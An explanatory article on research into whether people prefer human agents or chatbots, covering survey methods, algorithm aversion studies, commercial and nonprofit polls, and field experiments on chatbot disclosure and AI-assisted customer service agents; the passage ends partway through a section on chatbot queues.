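# Do people want a human or a chatbot? Evidence from customer service, medicine and crisis support

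## How researchers measure whether people want a human

A chatbot is software that converses with people by text or voice. Companies use chatbots to answer customers who would once have reached a human agent. Patients ask them medical questions, and some people in acute distress type to one instead of contacting a suicide crisis line by phone, text or chat. In polls, many people say they would rather have a human in these situations. Large numbers still use chatbots, and in some experiments people lean towards the chatbot.

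Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how researchers ask the question. A person may prefer a human, all else being equal, but refuse to wait twenty minutes for one. She may also dislike the idea of a chatbot but be content with the one she used. Psychologists, economists and market researchers measure these attitudes and choices with different methods, which do not always produce the same result.

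### One billing dispute, five methods

Suppose a phone company has charged a customer twice for the same month, and she wants her $40 back. Either a human agent or a chatbot could handle her complaint. (The example and the figures used with it below are invented.)

The cheapest way to learn what people want is an opinion poll. A pollster describes the situation to a thousand people and reports the percentage who would prefer a human agent to a chatbot. A good sample can represent a whole country. But respondents give up nothing by answering "human", and the question usually doesn't mention the wait, the price or whether the chatbot can issue a refund, so they fill in those details themselves. Wording matters too, since the same people could easily say yes to both "Would you prefer to speak to a person?" and "Would you use a chatbot to avoid a twenty-minute wait?"

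In a vignette experiment, people read versions of a story that differ in one detail, then give a rating or make a choice. For example, the story might describe a customer who was charged twice for a $40 purchase. Half of the participants read that a human agent looked into the charge, and the other half read that a chatbot did. Both groups then rate the service from 1 to 7. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear gap between the two average ratings can be attributed to that detail. The weakness is that participants only read about the problem and have not lost $40 or talked to a chatbot themselves.

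Researchers can also ask some people how much they would pay to switch from a chatbot to a human agent for a dispute, and ask others how much they would pay for the opposite switch. If the first group would pay $3 on average and the second $1, people value the human more, and the difference shows roughly by how much. This method can identify preferences that are common but weak. For example, 80% of respondents might pick the human in a poll while hardly any would pay a dollar for one. However, people tend to offer more when the money is imaginary than when it is their own.

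Conjoint analysis varies several features at once. Participants see sets of offers that differ in provider, accuracy and price, and pick one from each set. From these picks, a statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from an offer's appeal, called its part-worth. Suppose a human agent adds 3 points over a chatbot, each extra 10 percentage points of disputes solved adds 2, and each dollar of cost subtracts 1. Measured against a free chatbot that solves 80% of disputes, a human agent who also solves 80% but charges a $2 fee scores 3 − 2 = 1. A free chatbot that solves 90% scores 2, so it is the more appealing offer. With equal success rates and no fee, the human would score 3 points higher, and the chatbot would have to solve 15 percentage points more disputes to match that.

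People can dislike chatbots and still choose one because other considerations matter more to them. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) describes reluctance towards medical AI this way, based partly on a conjoint study. The paper replies to *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020), which pointed out that participants in Longoni and colleagues' research chose the AI when it was more accurate than the human.

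The remaining method, the field experiment, does not rely on people imagining a situation. It is a randomised study of real customers or patients in their ordinary setting. For example, a phone company could randomly assign callers with billing complaints to a human agent or a chatbot, then count how many hung up, got their money back or cancelled their contract. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, used a similar design on a small scale. They ran real advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked on the ad for a human and 0.5% on the ad for an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no difference. The method is attractive because the people who clicked did not know they were expressing a preference. However, clicking did not commit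 them to anything, and they had not yet received any advice to judge.

Economists call what people say they would choose their stated preference, and what they choose when the choice is real their revealed preference. Polls and vignettes yield stated preferences, as do hypothetical prices and most conjoint studies. Field experiments yield revealed ones. Many laboratory experiments fall somewhere between, because participants choose for real money but the sums are small and the researchers set the task. The gap can look enormous. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that more than a billion people navigate with Google Maps, while people in studies prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions. (That comparison is not clean, since finding a route and choosing a treatment are very different tasks.)

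Revealed preference can also mislead when a human is hard to reach. A customer who settles a dispute with a chatbot at two in the morning may have had nobody else to contact, and a company that hides its phone number will record heavy chatbot use.

### One option at a time, or two side by side

Some of these methods show people a single option and others show several, and this alone can change the result. Hsee (1996) described two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, but people who saw both preferred the torn one.

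People can see that a torn cover is bad without comparing dictionaries, but hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later generalized this into the evaluability hypothesis, which says that a feature that is hard to judge by itself has little effect on people's judgments until they can compare it with a second option.

In the billing dispute, showing the two options side by side could help or hurt the chatbot. A customer who rates the chatbot alone will mostly think about whether she got her $40. If she also sees a human agent, the contrast between person and machine may matter more to her. But a success rate of 85% is hard to judge by itself, and a comparison would favour the chatbot if the human agents managed only 70%. Polls nearly always set the two options side by side and vignette experiments often do not, so a poll with a large majority for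 humans and an experiment with a small gap in ratings can both be right.

Side-by-side comparisons give people more information than separate ratings, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this doesn't necessarily make them more trustworthy. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains his view that people with full information can still focus on the wrong detail. For example, they may prefer a dictionary with 20,000 entries to one with 10,000, even though the bigger one is harder to carry and slower to search. Most customers meet whichever helper the company has put in front of them, so a separate rating is often closer to their situation. Customers do make a side-by-side choice when a screen offers "chat now, or wait for an agent."

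The two methods can also give the same result. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 154 participants guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave them advice. Participants with a single adviser relied on the advice more when they believed it came from an algorithm than from another participant. Of those who could choose their adviser, 75% chose the algorithm.

### How big is a difference?

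A gap of 0.6 on a rating scale and a gap of $2 in willingness to pay are hard to compare. Researchers therefore convert them into a common unit, the effect size, most often in the form of Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

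In an earlier experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The researchers scored each participant by the fraction of the distance they had moved towards the advice, so someone who went from 143 to 153 scored 0.5. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm averaged 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people averaged 0.30. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.35, so the difference was about 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.15 / 0.36).

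By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose the phone company's customers rate human agents 5.1 out of 7 and the chatbot 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d is 0.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the typical customer of a human agent is more satisfied than about two thirds of the chatbot's customers. Newspapers could fairly report that customers prefer humans, even though many of the chatbot's users would be happy with it. Meta-analyses rely on d to pool the results of many experiments.

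### From Meehl to algorithm appreciation

Research on people who avoid useful machines is older than chatbots. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of predicting outcomes such as college grades or parole violations, the judgment of a clinician or counsellor and a simple statistical formula. The formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one of the 16 to 20 studies he accepted, according to a passage from the book quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly better in 64, the human was clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64.

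This work measured accuracy, not what people wanted. Meehl noticed that colleagues disliked his conclusion, and in 1986 he listed reasons, including fear for their jobs and a feeling that an equation treats a person as "an it rather than as a thou". But for decades the evidence for such resistance was mostly anecdotal.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested people's preference for human judgment in five studies with about 2,400 participants. Participants forecast how well MBA students had done, or how US states ranked for airline passengers, and chose whether their cash bonus should depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make mistakes chose it less often, although it was more accurate than the humans in every study and most of those who had watched both had seen it do better. The human forecasts contained 15–29%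 more error than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% more in the airline task.

Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" for any tendency to prefer human judgment to that of an algorithm that is equally good or better. That is broader than what the 2015 paper found, and Logg and colleagues complain that other authors cite it as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. In that paper, participants who had not seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. The result suggests that the phone company's customer might try the chatbot willingly, see it misread her bill once, and insist on a human from then on, though she would forgive a human agent for the same mistake.

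Logg and colleagues named the opposite tendency algorithm appreciation. They gave people identical advice under different labels, on song rankings and romantic attraction as well as body weight, and people moved further towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The 119 academics they asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the reverse, on average. In an airline forecasting task, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's forecast over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. The human adviser in most of these experiments was an anonymous stranger, or an average of strangers, with no special skill, and people have much more reason to choose a trained agent who can cancel a charge.

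Castelo and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two camps. In six experiments with more than 56,000 people, they found that people trust algorithms more with tasks that seem objective and measurable than with those that seem to require intuition or feeling. People were also warier of algorithms when more was at stake. How objective a task seems can be influenced. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a Facebook test in which more people clicked on an ad for algorithmic dating advice when it praised the use of quantifiable data. A billing dispute can be an objective task or one that calls for feeling. Spotting a duplicate charge is arithmetic, but asking the company to waive a late fee because of a death in the family is an appeal to someone's sympathy.

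A simple choice between a human and a chatbot doesn't show why someone prefers the human. She may think the human will do the job better, or she may dislike dealing with a machine however capable it is. Better chatbots should weaken only the first kind of preference. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, designed an online experiment to separate the two, using both objective and subjective economic questions.

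### What "chatbot" meant then and what it means now

Hardly any participants in these founding experiments talked to a machine, so the experiments measure what people think of an idea or a label. Dietvorst and colleagues define an algorithm as any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, and their participants saw only its numbers. In the weight-guessing experiment, the algorithm appeared only as a line of text above an estimate, and in the medical conjoint study, the AI provider appeared only as the word "Robotic" in a list of features.

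Most working chatbots at the time were scripted. When a customer typed "you charged me twice", the software matched the word "charge" to a list and offered her buttons for viewing or paying her bill. If nothing matched, it repeated the menu or transferred her to a human agent. These programs were predictable, and their failures were obvious. When a customer asked for a human, often only a human could solve her problem.

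Since about 2023, companies have increasingly built chatbots on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write fluent replies to open-ended questions. In 2026, such a chatbot can follow the customer's account of what happened, ask which of the two charges she recognises and, if the company has given it access, check her bill and refund the $40. It can also make a different kind of error. It may describe a refund policy that does not exist as confidently as a real one, and she may not notice until the money fails to arrive. Because its prose can pass for a person's, she may also not know whether she is talking to a person or an AI. Researchers therefore now have to vary disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and measure its effect separately.

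Older results therefore need sorting before anyone applies them to current systems. Studies of how customers reacted to scripted menus largely measured reactions to a poor product. Findings about imagined AI may hold up better, but not indefinitely, since Castelo and colleagues report that people rely more on algorithms they already know. Experience could instead make people rely on algorithms less, if the 2015 finding about visible mistakes also holds for mistakes in fluent answers. Even a 2026 poll has this problem, because "chatbot" covers both generations of software and a respondent may be thinking of a scripted menu that failed her five years ago.

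## What customers say in polls: the Gartner survey of 2026 and others

The claim that customers want a human comes mainly from polls, many of them run by companies that sell to customer service departments. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to managers, runs some of the most quoted. In February and March 2026 it surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers. Gartner (2026) found that 87% think it essential for a company that uses generative AI (the kind that writes its own replies) to offer a way to reach a human agent. Half said that such AI makes their interactions easier. A month later, Gartner (2026) added that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience.

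### One customer, three answers

One person can give all three answers. Suppose the customer with the duplicate $40 charge gets her refund from a chatbot in two minutes. She will probably agree that the AI made things easier, and she may also want a phone number for when the chatbot can't help. If it sends her round the same menu three times the following month, she may never use it again. If Gartner asked its whole sample about the first two views, at least 37% agreed with both (87 + 50 − 100).

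The 87% measures demand for an option, and people often want options they seldom use. The option also makes the chatbot more attractive to some customers. When Gartner asked those who were unwilling to engage with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human agent. Other polls found similar demand. SurveyMonkey's *Customer service trends & statistics for 2026* cites 89% from the web host Kinsta and 78% from Twilio, which makes software that companies use to automate calls and messages.

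The 27% resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But Gartner's release has no matching figure for human agents, so it doesn't show that customers forgive people more readily than chatbots. Customers may say they would leave any service that had let them down.

### What customers did the last time they needed help

Gartner also found that 7% of customers had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent dealings with a customer service department, although 49% said they would have been willing to use one if the company had provided it. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, attributes the gap to past chatbots that misunderstood people or made it harder to reach a human. Some of the gap may also come from customers whose company had no chatbot, or who didn't notice that it had one.

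Gartner (2026) reported in July that customers were about three times as likely to turn to an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as to the company's own chatbot. Since 7% used the company's chatbot, that implies roughly a fifth used an outside tool. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022. Large language models therefore drew customers to outside tools but did little to draw them to company chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question.

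These customers do not seem to object to machines as such, since they chose on their own to take their problem to one. A general chatbot can explain a refund policy or draft a complaint, and it isn't designed to keep customers off the company's phone line. However, it can't see a customer's bill or issue a refund. Keller notes that people still go to the company for transactions, account details and more complex issues. The outside tool may therefore replace the help page or a web search more often than it replaces a human agent, and some of the customers who used one probably ended up on the phone anyway.

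Customers increasingly expect chatbots to do things for them as well as answer questions. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them, and the share is 74% among business customers. A company chatbot that only answers questions, even correctly, competes poorly with those tools.

### The 64% who wanted companies not to use AI

Before this survey, Gartner's most quoted number on the subject came from a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers, 64% of whom said they would prefer that companies didn't use AI in customer service (Gartner, 2024). The survey also found that 53% might take their business elsewhere on learning that a company planned to serve its customers with AI. CX Today's *Customers Reject AI for Customer Service, Still Crave a Human Touch* adds that the respondents came from four continents.

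Tech Newsday's *Customers concerned about AI customer service* (2024) reports that customers' most common worry, at 60%, was that AI would make it harder to reach a person. Job losses came second, and wrong answers came third at 42%. Two years later, 87% of customers called access to a human essential.

Tech Newsday also describes the 64% as people who prefer human customer service over AI, which is not quite what Gartner reported. A customer can want companies to avoid AI because she fears for human agents' jobs, and still be content to use a chatbot herself. She may also object to software she never interacts with, such as a program that suggests replies to the human agent on the phone. Gartner's 2026 releases don't repeat the question, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether opposition has grown or shrunk.

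### Who pays for the polls

Companies that sell human service and companies that sell AI both publish polls in which customers prefer humans, but they recommend different remedies. AnswerConnect, which answers telephone calls for other businesses, has the slogan "Pledge People, Not Bots" and advises its readers to keep humans at the centre. Verint sells AI tools for customer service. Its content marketing manager, Ballard, argues in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* that customers choose humans because the AI they encounter fails too often, and that businesses should therefore install AI that can complete tasks. Pega, which also sells such software, draws much the same lesson in *Consumers Demand More from AI-Powered Customer Service, Says Research*.

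Parloa, which builds AI agents for customer service, commissioned a poll about customers' patience. The most common top complaint was "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me", which 25.9% chose, ahead of long hold times at 22.8%. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, notes that the results are unflattering to Parloa's own line of business. But a complaint about bots that don't understand customers does not necessarily hurt a company selling a better bot.

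| Poll | What the sponsor sells | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerConnect, by OnePoll | Human call answering | 6,000 adults in the US, UK and Canada, May 2026 | A real person or AI when contacting a business | 85% prefer a person |
| SurveyMonkey | Survey software | 2,017 US adults, December 2025 | A human or an AI agent | 79% "strongly prefer" a human |
| Pega, by YouGov | AI software for companies | 4,748 adults in the UK and US, November 2025 | Human-led support or generative AI chatbots | 66% prefer human-led support, 2% want only chatbots |
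| Ballard, for Verint | AI tools for customer service | 5,000 US consumers, early 2026 | A human or AI | 61% prefer a human, 39% AI |
| Tangermann, on Parloa's poll | AI agents | 1,001 US adults, published June 2026 | An automated system that resolves their issue nine times out of ten | 85% very or somewhat likely to embrace it |

The answering service and the AI seller each reported 85%. A sponsor can get a useful result without tampering with the answers, because it chooses the question and the headline number. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, titled a 2025 release *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*. The title is based on a finding that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, which means that more than four in five saw some.

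Some of the numbers are also less reliable than their decimals and sample sizes suggest. SurveyMonkey reports that 79% of Americans strongly prefer a human, but gives 70% for women and 60% for men, which cannot average 79%. Perhaps the 79% includes people with a milder preference. The same page also lists people's reasons for preferring a human, with percentages identical to those in SurveyMonkey's *Consumers push back against AI in customer service*, an earlier poll that apparently dates from April 2023 and in which 90% preferred humans. Anyone who collects such statistics from marketing pages risks counting old opinions as new ones.

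### How the wording moves the answer

In Verint's poll of 5,000 people, 61% preferred a human agent and 39% preferred AI. Of those who preferred a human, 69% said they would switch to automated self-service if it could fully resolve their issue. They make up 42% of all respondents (0.61 × 0.69). Together with the 39% who already preferred AI, that means 81% would accept automation that resolved their issue, while 19% would still want a human. The poll therefore supports both "most customers prefer a human" and "four in five customers would accept automation", depending on whether that condition is included.

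But the follow-up question assures customers that the machine will solve their problem, without assuring them that a human agent would. In a study by Metrigy, a research firm, 84.9% of consumers preferred a human agent, and 80.1% still did when assured that either would resolve the issue, according to Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents*. HubSpot, a maker of marketing and customer service software, surveyed 15,000 consumers in seven markets with SurveyMonkey. Four in five would still choose human support if both the wait and the outcome were the same, CX Dive reports.

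These results don't contradict Verint's, because a customer can be willing to use a chatbot that works and still prefer a human who works just as well. Ballard attributes the preference to unreliable AI, which implies that it should mostly disappear once the AI is reliable. But in Metrigy's study, promising a solution changed the answers of fewer than five people in a hundred. Either most customers who prefer a human care about something other than the outcome, such as empathy, or they didn't believe the promise. Someone who has spent twenty minutes shouting "agent" at a phone menu has reason to doubt that the machine will resolve her issue, even if the pollster tells her to assume it will. And when the outcome and wait are the same, a customer gives up nothing by choosing the human, so even a slight preference can decide her answer.

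Chatbots do better in polls that ask whether people are comfortable with them than in polls that ask whether people prefer them to a human. Adobe Express, a design tool, surveyed 1,005 US consumers in November 2025, and 61% felt comfortable having conversations with AI customer service systems, according to MarketingProfs' *How People Feel About Customer Service AI Chatbots*. Verint's figure for people who prefer a human is also 61%. Many people could be comfortable talking to a chatbot and still prefer a human.

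In the OnePoll surveys, far more people preferred a human than said they would refuse to deal with AI. ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025) prints the questions from the October 2025 round, which also had 6,000 respondents. Respondents were asked "would you rather speak to a real person, or AI?" about several types of business, with no mention of a wait. For local services, 85% chose the person. When asked what they would do if they called a business and reached AI, 29% said they would hang up, 33% would continue, and 33% were unsure or said it depended. ServiceForge rounds the 29% up to one in three and equates it with losing every third job. A business owner could as easily conclude that most people who would rather have a human might stay on the line.

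By May 2026, the share who would hang up had reached 31%, the general preference for a person had risen from 83% to 85%, and the preference for AI had fallen from 7% to 5%. The chief executive quoted by AnswerConnect (2026) describes this as people "actively rejecting" AI, but a two-point change in seven months is weak evidence for that.

The result changes again when people can say they have no preference. Answering Service Care's *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, from a company that also answers calls for other businesses, draws on a July 2026 survey of 2,003 US consumers that offered this option. For a call to the emergency number 911, 64% of Midwesterners and 54% of people in the Northeast wanted a human. When AnswerConnect asked people to choose between a person and AI, 84% wanted a person for a call to an estate agent. Hardly anybody can care more about reaching a human at an estate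 agent than at 911, so the difference more likely comes from the answer options, and perhaps some careless responses.

### Polls without a commercial sponsor

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumer rights, doesn't sell customer service products to companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) also has the strongest sample of these polls. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, questioned 4,073 adults in September and October 2025 from a panel it had recruited from randomly selected households. SurveyMonkey used an online panel without random selection.

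The survey covers only banks, insurers and other financial companies. Of all respondents, 46% said they had encountered AI in a customer service chatbot at such a company. Among these, 36% felt generally positive about the experience, 42% felt negative, and 22% had no opinion. Chatbots were the only one of seven uses of AI with more negative experiences than positive ones. For fraud alerts, 70% of those who had encountered AI felt positive. Negative experiences were not a majority for any of the seven uses, although the report's summary states that most people have negative experiences with AI in financial services.

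While 42% of respondents named better customer service among their main wishes for financial companies, only 18% saw it as one of the biggest benefits of AI, and 32% listed worse service among the biggest risks. The survey also asked about AI that acts on a customer's behalf without approval each time, and 47% said they would be more comfortable if they could speak with a human at any time to override or stop it. No other safeguard on the list was more popular. This agrees with Gartner's result about access to a human, although the percentage is much lower.

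YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll that names no sponsor, found similar opinions in the US. Of 1,128 adults, 32% thought AI had had a positive impact on customer service and 38% a negative one. The rest saw no real impact or didn't know. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

In both polls roughly four in ten people gave negative answers, about half the share who choose the human in most commercial polls. Respondents did not compare AI with a person in either poll. As with Hsee's dictionaries, a chatbot that seems tolerable by itself may seem worse next to a human agent.

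### Age and type of problem

Younger people are more open to chatbots in most of these polls, but the size of the difference depends on the question. In Verint's survey, 59% of 18-to-34-year-olds preferred AI, while up to 77% of older groups preferred a human. When SurveyMonkey asked people to assume equal speed and quality, only 14% of Generation Z (born from the late 1990s on) preferred AI, against 4% of baby boomers. The gap between 59% and 14% probably exists because many young people choose AI expecting it to be faster, and SurveyMonkey's question removed that advantage.

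Experience also differs by age. In a US survey described in Hospitality Net's *Ten AI Customer Service Statistics for 2026 That Will Shape Your CX*, 54% of Generation Z had resolved a customer service issue without a human, compared with 34% of baby boomers. Consumer Reports, however, found no notable demographic differences in how comfortable people were with AI in financial situations. People who use AI chatbots were not much more comfortable than people who don't.

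Young people may also be losing some of their enthusiasm for chatbots. Ballard reports that the preference for human agents rose 18% in a year among 18-to-34-year-olds, and 5% overall. He doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The young group's preference reached 41%, up from 23% if he means percentage points, or from about 35% if he means a relative increase. Gallup, which polls with Bentley University and doesn't sell chatbots, also found in 2026 that Americans, and especially young adults, had cooled towards AI, including how businesses use it.

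Preferences also depend on the type of problem. SurveyMonkey's respondents preferred a human by 85% to 5% for a financial or billing dispute, and by 78% to 10% for a question about data security or privacy. The gap was narrower for questions about prices (71% to 12%) and for giving negative feedback (67% to 13%). In SurveyMonkey's earlier poll, 59% were comfortable using AI to return an item and 65% to order food or drink. SurveyMonkey also found that 44% of consumers preferred self-service when making a purchase, but 91% preferred an employee to a chatbot when they called a customer service line.

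People seem to want a human most when something has gone wrong and they have something to lose. The same pattern appears outside customer service. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,500 US adults in March 2026, found that Americans were comfortable with AI for impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading. They were less comfortable when the consequences affected them directly, as with taxes or personal finances.

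Billing disputes drew the largest majority for humans on SurveyMonkey's list, even though spotting a duplicate charge is one of the most objective tasks in customer service. This complicates the finding of Castelo and colleagues that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks. In a dispute over money, the higher stakes may matter more to customers than the objectivity of the task. Customers may also expect the company to resist, and want someone they can argue with.

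Consumer Reports asked about almost the same situation without offering a human as the alternative. Among people to whom the situation applied, 35% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable with a "chatbot that can access your account and fix a billing issue". That is seven times the share who preferred AI for a billing dispute in SurveyMonkey's poll. The other 65% were uncomfortable, but we can't tell from the question how many doubted that a chatbot could fix their bill and how many didn't want it looking at their account.

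## Sales calls and service queues: what customers do when they meet a chatbot

A customer who hangs up on a chatbot may miss an offer she would have liked, and one who leaves it to queue for a human agent may lose ten minutes of her day. Several research teams have recorded these decisions, which have consequences for the customer that answering a pollster does not. Some teams worked with companies that were phoning real customers, and others ran online experiments in which participants had to sit through the waits they chose.

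### A sales call from a chatbot

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, studied a financial services company that phoned more than 6,200 customers with a highly structured sales pitch. Customers were randomly assigned to a proficient salesperson, an inexperienced one or a voice chatbot. Those assigned to the chatbot were also randomly assigned to learn that it was a machine at the start of the conversation, at the end, only after buying something, or never, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal.

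Customers who didn't know that the caller was a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to a proficient salesperson, and four times as often as those who spoke to an inexperienced one. Telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut its purchase rate by more than 79.7%, to slightly below that of the inexperienced salespeople.

The disclosure didn't make the chatbot less competent, so the change came from the customers. They became curt, their calls were much shorter, and Luo and colleagues report that some ended the call early. The researchers attribute the lost sales to customers perceiving the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

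The experiment is strong evidence that disclosure caused the drop, because the researchers randomly chose which customers heard it, and the result held when they accounted for hang-ups. It is weaker evidence for the explanation. A customer who learns that a sales call is automated may take it for spam, or feel free to hang up on a machine when she would have let a person finish. She might then call the chatbot ignorant because she had already decided not to listen.

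Customers reacted less badly if they had previous experience of AI or learned late that they were talking to a chatbot. Late disclosure protects the company's sales more than it protects the customer, who has already decided without a fact that would have mattered to her. Companies also can't use it where the law requires disclosure at the start. The effect of experience suggests that the negative reaction should have weakened since 2019, as chatbots became common, but the Consumer Reports survey found little sign that using them makes people more comfortable with AI at financial companies.

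Purchases are an odd measure of what customers want, because they show what is good for the seller. Someone who turns down a financial product after learning that a machine is pitching it may have avoided a bad purchase. The customers also hadn't asked for the call and had no problem to solve, so they could hang up more easily than the woman with the duplicate $40 charge, who phones the company to get her money back.

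### Truck drivers and a chatbot dispatcher

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested disclosure on calls that the recipients had more reason to want. YunYou Freight, a large Chinese truck-sharing platform that matches loads with drivers, used a voice chatbot to phone 11,000 drivers. The chatbot asked whether they still drove a certain route and described a load that needed moving. The researchers randomly varied whether the greeting disclosed that the caller was a chatbot, and whether the chatbot used human-sounding speech, in the form of interjections such as "well" and "eh", filler words such as "that, uh", or both.

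The table shows changes in percentage points relative to a plain chatbot without disclosure, based on the regressions in Xu and colleagues' online appendix. In those regressions, the plain chatbot's baseline rates were about 85% for responding and 35% for showing an intention to take the load.

| What the driver heard | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
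| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, filler words and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure reduced responses to the platform by about an eighth, but it had no measurable effect on how many drivers wanted the load. Perhaps most of the drivers who dropped out would have declined anyway. In the sales calls, by contrast, disclosure cut purchases by four-fifths.

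The drivers and the bank's customers had different things at stake. A driver earns money from the load, already has a relationship with the platform and, if interested, settles the price with a person later. The researchers printed one sample call for each of the six versions, and in five of them the driver asked about the pay. The bank's customers had to decide whether to hand over their own money based on what the caller told them. Castelo and colleagues found that people are warier of algorithms when more is at stake, which would predict the difference in how the two groups responded, although the two experiments also differ in country, product and outcome.

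The disclosure was also fairly easy to miss. The greeting described the caller as "an AI customer service" from the company, and the next line introduced the same voice as the dispatcher. A more direct statement might have reduced responses further.

Human-sounding speech helped even when drivers were told that a chatbot was calling. When the chatbot that said "uh" and "well" disclosed what it was, drivers responded 5.5 points less often than when it did not, but they were no less interested in the load. Xu and colleagues suggest that such speech builds trust, and found that drivers revealed more information to the chatbot that used it. The platform adopted the human-sounding version after the experiment. Among 572 drivers it called both before and after the change, responses rose by 6.8 points and intentions to take a load by 12.4, though this comparison has no control group.

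All the calls in this experiment came from a chatbot, so it didn't test whether drivers would have preferred a human dispatcher. Although it was published later, the experiment took place before companies began to build chatbots on large language models. The platform had adopted the new speech by the end of 2022.

### When AI writes and a human agent sends

More recent trials have mostly used AI to assist human agents. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 online chats. Agents who could use AI-suggested replies answered 22% faster and wrote more messages. Their messages also scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy. When a person's name was on the message, AI could therefore supply the empathy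 that customers on the sales calls found lacking in a disclosed chatbot.

The speed sometimes backfired. When a human agent took over from an automated chatbot that had failed to solve the problem and then replied very quickly, some customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Their mood worsened, and slower replies improved it. A human who seems like a bot can evidently provoke some of the same negative reactions as a chatbot that discloses what it is.

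AI suggestions also barely changed the sentiment of customers with repeated complaints, since a kinder message doesn't fix a problem such as a delivery that keeps going missing.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar split between the conversation and the problem. They ran their experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, which receives about 400,000 chat requests a day about refunds, returns and other after-sales problems. Customers start with a chatbot that picks from a fixed set of solutions, and can move to a human agent if it fails. Alibaba gave a randomly chosen group of these agents an assistant that uses its Qwen language models to diagnose the customer's problem and propose a solution. Agents could send the suggested text, edit it or ignore it.

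With the assistant, agents finished chats sooner and got higher ratings from customers. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, so the higher ratings may not mean that more problems were solved. Customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often gave brief replies such as "yes, OK".

The gains went mainly to the agents whom customers had previously rated lowest. The top fifth got worse ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers had to come back. Agents at Taobao handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each conversation when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted a routine that already worked.

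These trials weaken the distinction between human and chatbot, because a customer who insists on a human agent in 2026 may get one who sends replies written by a language model.

### Whether to join the chatbot's queue

Many companies let customers choose between a human and a chatbot, which none of the experiments so far did. The chatbot is usually available at once, while the human has a queue. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, by Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, begins with a survey of 400 people about a recent service episode. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of those who dealt with a human agent. But chatbots had resolved 34–42% of requests, compared with 79–87% for human agents. Customers rated chatbots 2.2 out of 5 on average and human agents 3.1.

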